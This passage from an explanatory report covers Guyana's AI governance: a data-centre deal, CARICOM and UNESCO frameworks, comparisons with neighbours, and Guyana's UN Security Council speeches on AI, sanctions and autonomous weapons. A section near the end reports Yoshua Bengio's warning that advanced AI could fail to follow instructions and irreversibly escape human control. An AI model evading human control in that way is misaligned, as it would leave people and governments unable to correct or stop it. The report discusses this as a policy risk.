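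A year after the announcement, there is no clear public evidence that the MoU has become a binding contract or that construction has begun. The contractor Lindsayca was still building the power plant when the MoU was announced, and there is no firm evidence that the plant was supplying the grid by December 2026. The existing supply was unreliable. Kaieteur News reported in November 2026 that customers in Berbice, in the east of the country, were getting half off their electricity bills after a 45-hour blackout. The cause may have been a network fault rather than a shortage of generation, but the people affected will reasonably ask why a foreign data centre should get a dedicated supply.

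To address concerns about power, the government proposes a behind-the-meter arrangement that would keep the data centre off the public grid. This works only if there is enough gas for both the centre and the plant, and if the centre pays a fair price for its share. If the gas is sold too cheaply, the public would be subsidising computing that is mostly exported.

Water use is harder to assess. Some cooling systems evaporate large volumes of water, while closed systems use much less but often need more electricity. The announcement doesn't describe a design, so there is little basis for alarm or reassurance. An environmental review with published figures for water, noise and emissions would help.

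Ali has said that the investment will create jobs, expand education and support new digital industries. The training could be valuable, but the announcement gives no figures for trainees or permanent jobs, and large data centres usually need far more workers during construction than afterwards. Most of the lasting gain would probably have to come from taxes, gas sales and local access to the data centre's computers, which all depend on terms that the two sides have not made public.

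### What the regional route can do

Guyana could also get its AI rules through CARICOM, although the regional bodies have so far produced only advice. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, released a Caribbean AI Policy Roadmap in November 2024 after consulting more than 1,000 people and organisations. It builds on UNESCO's non-binding 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 member states adopted. UNESCO also offers countries a readiness assessment that identifies gaps in their laws and institutions, but the Task Force found no report of one for Guyana.

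The Caribbean Telecommunications Union, an intergovernmental body, set up the Task Force with a one-year mandate to recommend harmonised policies. Its members came from governments, universities, companies and civil society. They presented their final report at a forum in Trinidad on 23 and 24 July 2026, where the chair, Craig Ramlal, called regional collaboration the minimum viable scale for success, according to the Trinidad Guardian's *Caribbean launches regional AI framework to guide digital future* (2026). The argument is strongest for dealing with large AI vendors, because 15 governments with the same contract terms might get a global company to agree to an audit that a country of a million people can't easily demand alone.

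The Task Force's proposals became less ambitious over time. At its launch, it was expected to develop model legislation, according to Guyana Times' *Caribbean AI Task Force launched to guide ethical, inclusive AI development*. Its *Interim Report* (2025) called for model laws on transparency, risk classification and "liability for AI-driven decisions", and a registry of approved systems. The final recommendations keep transparency and risk classification as minimum standards but leave out liability and the registry. Liability was probably the most useful part for the guard with the refused claim.

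One of the final recommendations is that governments should try AI first in low-risk work, such as answering routine questions, and only later in deciding benefits or in law enforcement. Guyana's planned government chatbot, AskGov, would fit that order, but its plans for AI-assisted benefit claims and crime prediction would have to wait.

CARICOM can't impose any of this on Guyana by itself. Its heads of government can make decisions that bind member states under the Community's treaty, but those decisions create no rights or duties for people in Guyana until the country implements them through its own constitutional procedures. CARICOM also has no equivalent of the European Commission to enforce common rules. It has no general instrument on AI yet, although its members have spoken jointly about autonomous weapons.

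CARICOM has no binding, collective AI instrument, but neither do the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which have only strategies and voluntary guidance according to the Task Force's own table. The Task Force therefore overstates the gap when it calls CARICOM the only comparable bloc without one. Six Caribbean states have signed the Santiago Declaration, a non-binding Latin American statement on ethical AI, but Guyana has not.

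Guyana also has no reason to wait for other CARICOM members before acting at home, because its government can bring the Data Protection Act into force by issuing an order.

### Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago

Neither of these neighbours has an AI law or an adopted AI strategy, but both have done more of the preparatory work.

| | Guyana | Jamaica | Trinidad and Tobago |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | None published | Recommendations in 2025; policy in preparation | In development |
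| Body responsible for AI | None dedicated | Advisory task force | Ministry with an AI portfolio |
| UNESCO assessment | None reported | Complete | Under way |
| Data protection law | Passed 2023, not in force | In force, not fully enforced | Passed 2011, only partly in force |

Jamaica is developing its AI policy in stages. Its task force published recommendations in early 2025, and UNESCO delivered its readiness report in April 2026 as the government prepared to draft a national policy (Osbourne, *AI governance loading*, 2026). By August the task force was weeks away from opening public consultations, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *New AI platform launches as Ja prepares public debate on AI rules* (2026). These steps don't yet protect Jamaicans from faulty AI systems, but they give companies and citizens a text to debate before the government makes it law. Guyana could copy this approach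 at little cost.

Trinidad and Tobago is closer to Guyana in its ambitions, as it too wants large AI data centres. It created a Ministry of Public Administration and Artificial Intelligence in 2025, so it is clear which minister to question. In July 2026 its government promised to examine environmental, technical and regulatory concerns before any construction began, according to the Trinidad Guardian's *Govt says AI Data Centre concerns will be addressed* (2026). Six days later, the Trinidad Guardian's *Major data centre already in works in T&T but location a secret* (2026) reported that the government had already equipped a separate data centre and would not disclose its location. This secrecy may be sensible for security, but it makes the promise of open scrutiny harder to check.

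## What did Guyana say about AI at the Security Council?

Guyana served on the UN Security Council in 2024 and 2025 and gave three speeches there about AI. Each speaker raised the technological gap between rich and poor countries. By the last speech, Guyana was also proposing uses of AI for the Council's own work, such as catching people who break its sanctions. None of the speakers called for a treaty on autonomous weapons, although CARICOM had done so in 2023, and none discussed the possibility of people losing control of AI.

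### What an elected member can do

Five of the Council's 15 members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and can veto a resolution. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they can vote but not veto. A resolution needs nine votes, so an elected member can't block one alone, and its support may not change the result. In April 2024 Guyana backed a draft by Japan and the United States on nuclear weapons in space, which Russia vetoed. Less than a month later it backed a Russian draft on space weapons, which failed with only seven votes in favor. In *Statement by H.E. Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Permanent Representative of Guyana*, Guyana's ambassador to the UN described the second vote as consistent with the first.

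Members also take turns presiding for a month, and the president can choose a subject for a special debate. Guyana used its first turn, in February 2024, for climate change and food insecurity. In its second, Foreign Minister Hugh Todd led a debate on poverty and underdevelopment, according to Guyana Chronicle's *Guyana urges UN Security Council to tackle poverty as root cause* (2025). So AI was not the subject Guyana most wanted the Council to discuss, and it gave its AI speeches at meetings that other countries had called.

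Those meetings took three forms. A briefing opens with invited officials or experts, and Council members then respond. In an open debate, states outside the Council can speak too. When the Council resumed its September 2025 debate on AI, for example, the United Nations listed ministers from Singapore, Ukraine and Belarus among the speakers. Briefings and open debates are formal meetings, and the Council publishes the text of every speech. An Arria-formula meeting, named after a Venezuelan ambassador, is informal and produces no decisions or official record. States can easily try out ideas there, but nobody has to act on them.

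### Speeches on science and cyberspace in 2024

Guyana had set out much of its position before the Council held its first AI meeting of the term. In May 2024, Switzerland called an Arria-formula meeting on science, where Ambassador Trishala Persaud supported using satellite images and remote sensing to spot conflicts early. She said scientific tools could also supply reliable data for designing UN missions, and she named cyber warfare and autonomous weapons among the dangers.

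At the Council's open debate on cyberspace a month later, Guyana's foreign secretary said that AI could help governments find and counter cyber threats (*Statement by Mr. Robert Persaud, Foreign Secretary*). He suggested a global fund to pay for training, software and hardware in developing countries, and urged that no single country or company monopolise the technology. He also wanted the Council to join the discussion, even though other UN bodies were already holding it.

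There is a reasonable case for involving the Council, which can act quickly and bind every UN member. But the United States and China, which lead in AI, can each veto any Council action on it. A small state can also serve on the Council for only two years at a time, while it always has a vote in the General Assembly.

Guyana made its sharpest remarks in October 2024, at a briefing on scientific developments. In *Statement by H.E. Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Permanent Representative of Guyana*, Rodrigues-Birkett pointed out that most armed conflicts happen in developing countries, while most new military technology comes from elsewhere. She said the developing world must not become a "playground for the developers to test the lethal effect of their new tools". She asked for technology transfer, and for governments to take a larger part in developing technology instead of leaving it to private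 companies.

### December 2024: weapons and a global fund

The United States called the briefing of 19 December 2024, and its secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired it. In *Statement delivered by Her Excellency Ambassador Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Permanent Representative of Guyana*, Rodrigues-Birkett first said that AI could give the Council better evidence on climate, food shortages and conflict. She then said that armed forces were already programming weapons to select targets "without further human authorization".

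There was little public evidence for that claim. The best-known case comes from Libya, where a UN expert panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish that one had chosen and attacked a person by itself. There was better evidence for Rodrigues-Birkett's statement that AI had outperformed human pilots in simulations. In 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by the US military's research agency, although the program received its opponent's exact position from the simulator.

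Rodrigues-Birkett wanted "appropriate global regulations" for these weapons but did not say whether the regulations should be binding or what they should prohibit. She was more specific about development, endorsing the global fund for AI and the network of training centres that the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI had recommended three months earlier. She said small developing states would especially need the fund because the digital divide could cut them off from AI's benefits.

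Nine months after Guyana's speech, the UN was still discussing how to raise money for the fund. In September 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that he had presented a report on voluntary ways to finance AI training and equipment in developing countries, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a machine-made transcript.

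### April 2025: open AI and peacekeeping

Neishanta Benn, a minister counsellor at Guyana's UN mission, argued at an Arria-formula meeting on safe and inclusive AI that open AI systems could narrow the gap between developed and developing countries (*Statement by Ms. Neishanta Benn, Minister Counsellor, Permanent Mission of Guyana*). She did not define "open", but the word usually describes models that anyone can download, run and change. Such a model could suit Guyana because a ministry could run it on its own servers without sending citizens' records to a foreign company.

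Openness also makes misuse harder to prevent. Benn said that the risk would fall once developers had made open systems safe, secure and reliable. But users can often remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, and the developer can't recall copies already in circulation. The human oversight and control she called for are easier to achieve when a company runs the model and can cut off a customer. Open models may still be the best option for a small country, but openness and safety are harder to combine than Benn suggested.

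Her most practical proposals were for peacekeeping, where AI could help missions predict violence, understand what is happening around them and respond faster in difficult terrain. For example, a mission might use software to combine drone images with reports from villages and decide where to send a patrol. The software would be least reliable where few people report attacks, and those may be the places that most need a patrol.

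Benn warned that AI in peacekeeping could also violate international law or infringe "on the sovereignty of any nation". Drones and data collection can reveal a lot about the country that hosts a mission, so its government has an interest in who keeps the information. Guyana probably also had its own borders in mind, although Benn did not name Venezuela. Venezuela claims the Essequibo region, about two thirds of Guyana's land, and Rodrigues-Birkett had said in October that the digital world posed new challenges to territorial integrity.

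Her other recommendations were ordinary security measures that require no new treaty and little AI. She said countries should prepare plans for responding to cyber-attacks and share intelligence, and the UN should train peacekeepers to recognise disinformation.

### September 2025: sanctions

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the open debate of 24 September 2025, during the week when world leaders gather at the UN. Guyana's foreign minister, Todd, made four points, including the use of AI to evade sanctions and to detect evasion.

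Sanctions were a good choice of subject because the Council itself decides whose assets to freeze and which goods to block, and panels of experts investigate violations. The owner of a ship carrying banned oil could use AI to produce convincing cargo papers and fake companies. Investigators could use AI to find ships that broadcast false positions, by comparing those positions with satellite images. People would still have to check the results, since a mistake could put an innocent company on a sanctions list.

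Better AI detection tools are of little use to the Council if a permanent member can shut down the team that would run them. Russia shut down the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea by vetoing its renewal in March 2024.

Todd said the government was developing a domestic AI framework, but Guyana still had no published AI strategy or AI law in December 2026.

All three speeches raised unequal access to AI. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, Todd warned that AI could deepen the digital divide. The main change was in what Guyana asked of the Council. In December 2024 it mostly asked for a share of the benefits and left the Council to decide how to act on others' recommendations. By April it was proposing uses for AI in peacekeeping, and by September in sanctions.

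This change was smaller than it appears from the AI speeches alone. Trishala Persaud had already proposed early-warning tools in May 2024, and in October Rodrigues-Birkett spoke of "horizon-scanning tools" that could help the Council prevent conflicts. Guyana seems to have applied ideas from its science speeches to AI, and the proposals became more specific.

### Where the other members stood

Guyana's complaints were common among developing countries. Guyana and the Council's three African members often made joint statements as the A3+, but they spoke separately on AI. Algeria's foreign minister said in September that Africa had 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. He rejected the idea of Africa as a "lab rat" for new technology, a comment similar to Rodrigues-Birkett's remark about a playground 11 months earlier.

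Other countries asked more directly for rules. Sierra Leone wanted a global framework to limit the harm a few countries and private companies could do with so much power. Panama urgently called for international regulation of how countries develop and deploy AI, with transparency and equal access. Guyana agreed with the general aim, but its most distinctive contribution was its narrower point about sanctions.

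The United States changed its position the most over these two years. In December 2024 Rodrigues-Birkett praised General Assembly resolutions on AI that the United States and China had each put forward. By September 2025, under a new administration, the American delegate rejected any centralised international control of AI. He also dismissed concerns about social equity and existential risk as dangers to progress. This left little room for Guyana's argument about sharing the benefits of AI, and the objection came from a country with a veto.

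The Council adopted no resolution on AI during Guyana's term. It came closest in October 2024 with a presidential statement on scientific developments. Such statements need the agreement of all 15 members and carry less weight than a resolution. By September 2025, binding rules were out of reach because of the American position. A modest project, such as a trial of AI in one peacekeeping mission, might have been easier to agree on, and Guyana's later proposals suited that situation better than its early ones.

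### Losing control of AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who chairs the International AI Safety Report, briefed the September debate before Todd spoke. According to the UN's transcript, he said that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists did not know how to design systems that would reliably follow instructions. He thought that if AI kept improving without better safeguards, it could irreversibly escape anyone's control. He urged governments to prepare for this even if the probability was small.

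None of Guyana's three speakers addressed this danger. Benn came closest when she asked for human oversight, but she was talking about how people should use AI responsibly, while Bengio was asking whether they would still be able to control it. He also made a different request, for far more research on safe AI and technical means for countries to verify that others were keeping to an agreement.

A speech at the Council lasts only a few minutes, and Guyana builds no advanced AI, so its speakers understandably kept to subjects closer to home. The omission still matters because a small country would have no protection if a system built elsewhere escaped control. Bengio warned countries not to give up their sovereignty to companies or to the models those companies deploy. That part of his argument would have suited Guyana well, since it had been raising both sovereignty and monopoly since 2024.

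### Autonomous weapons

CARICOM, Guyana's regional bloc, had gone further on autonomous weapons than Guyana did at the Council. At a conference in Port of Spain, Trinidad, on 6 September 2023, CARICOM states issued a declaration calling for the "urgent pursuit" of a legally binding international instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* quotes the main terms. States would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or uncontrollable and can use force without meaningful human control, ban those designed to attack people, and regulate the rest.

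In the declaration, Caribbean governments feared that these weapons would reach gangs and other criminals, a concern that debates about war often leave out. They wanted a treaty to take account of policing and border security. The worry is sensible because smuggled guns already cause much of the region's violence. Small armed drones would be easier to smuggle than most military equipment, and a gang member could launch one and be far away when it attacked.

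The CARICOM states also encouraged work in the General Assembly, where they could all vote. One reason may be that many Caribbean countries did not belong to the convention on conventional weapons, under which the main talks were taking place, as InDepthNews reported in 2023.

In December 2023, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, with 152 countries in favour, four against and 11 abstaining, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Guyana voted for the next one a year later, which passed by 166 to three, with 15 abstentions, according to the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). A yes vote is only weak evidence of support for a treaty, because the United States, which has long opposed one, also voted yes. A third resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 164 to six, with seven abstentions, according to the UN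 General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

That month the Assembly also adopted a resolution to hold informal talks in Geneva on military AI more broadly. The vote was 167 to 5, with five abstentions, and the United States and Russia were among those against. Guyana neither voted against the resolution nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or was absent.

Benn returned to the subject in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, probably in October 2025. Cole reports in *EMERGING TECHNOLGIES POSE NEW THREATS TO GLOBAL SECURITY, SAYS GUYANA AT UN* that she listed AI and autonomous weapons among severe risks to peace and called for "a robust legal framework". She named only existing treaties on nuclear weapons and nuclear tests.

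Guyana probably had no objection to CARICOM's position. Its diplomats may have thought that the Assembly was the right place for a treaty and that CARICOM could make the case there. But Guyana was the only CARICOM state on the Council in those two years, and Guterres repeated his call for a binding ban by 2026 on 24 September 2025, so Todd could easily have added a sentence of support.

### Hong Kong and Istanbul

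Guyana made similar arguments outside the UN. In April 2025, the month of Benn's speech, Kwame McCoy, a minister in the Prime Minister's office, addressed a summit in Hong Kong supported by the Chinese and Hong Kong governments. According to the Guyana Chronicle's *Guyana calls for inclusive global AI governance at Hong Kong forum*, he asked leading countries to share research platforms and expertise with poorer ones, and called for training data that represents different cultures. Guyana had made much the same request at the American-led briefing four months earlier, and it seems willing to accept help from either China or the United States. McCoy also said that AI was already strengthening Guyana's health system and farming, which overstated the progress in health, since many of the health projects were still plans a year later.

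His speech to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a world body of national parliaments, in Istanbul in April 2026 dealt more with harm to individuals. He spoke about privacy, biased algorithms and fake intimate images, and said that AI-generated abuse disproportionately affects women and public figures. According to the Parliament of Guyana's *Guyana Advocates Parliamentary Action on Artificial Intelligence at IPU Assembly* (2026), he urged legislatures to pass specific protections against such abuse. He did not cite any Guyanese AI law or strategy. He also repeated Guyana's earlier point that small states need a place in global governance so that large powers and private interests do not dominate it.

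Guyana left the Council at the end of 2025. Village Voice News reported that Trinidad and Tobago, which hosted the 2023 conference on autonomous weapons, won a seat in June 2026. Its two-year term begins in January 2027, when it will be able to bring CARICOM's call for a treaty to the Council.
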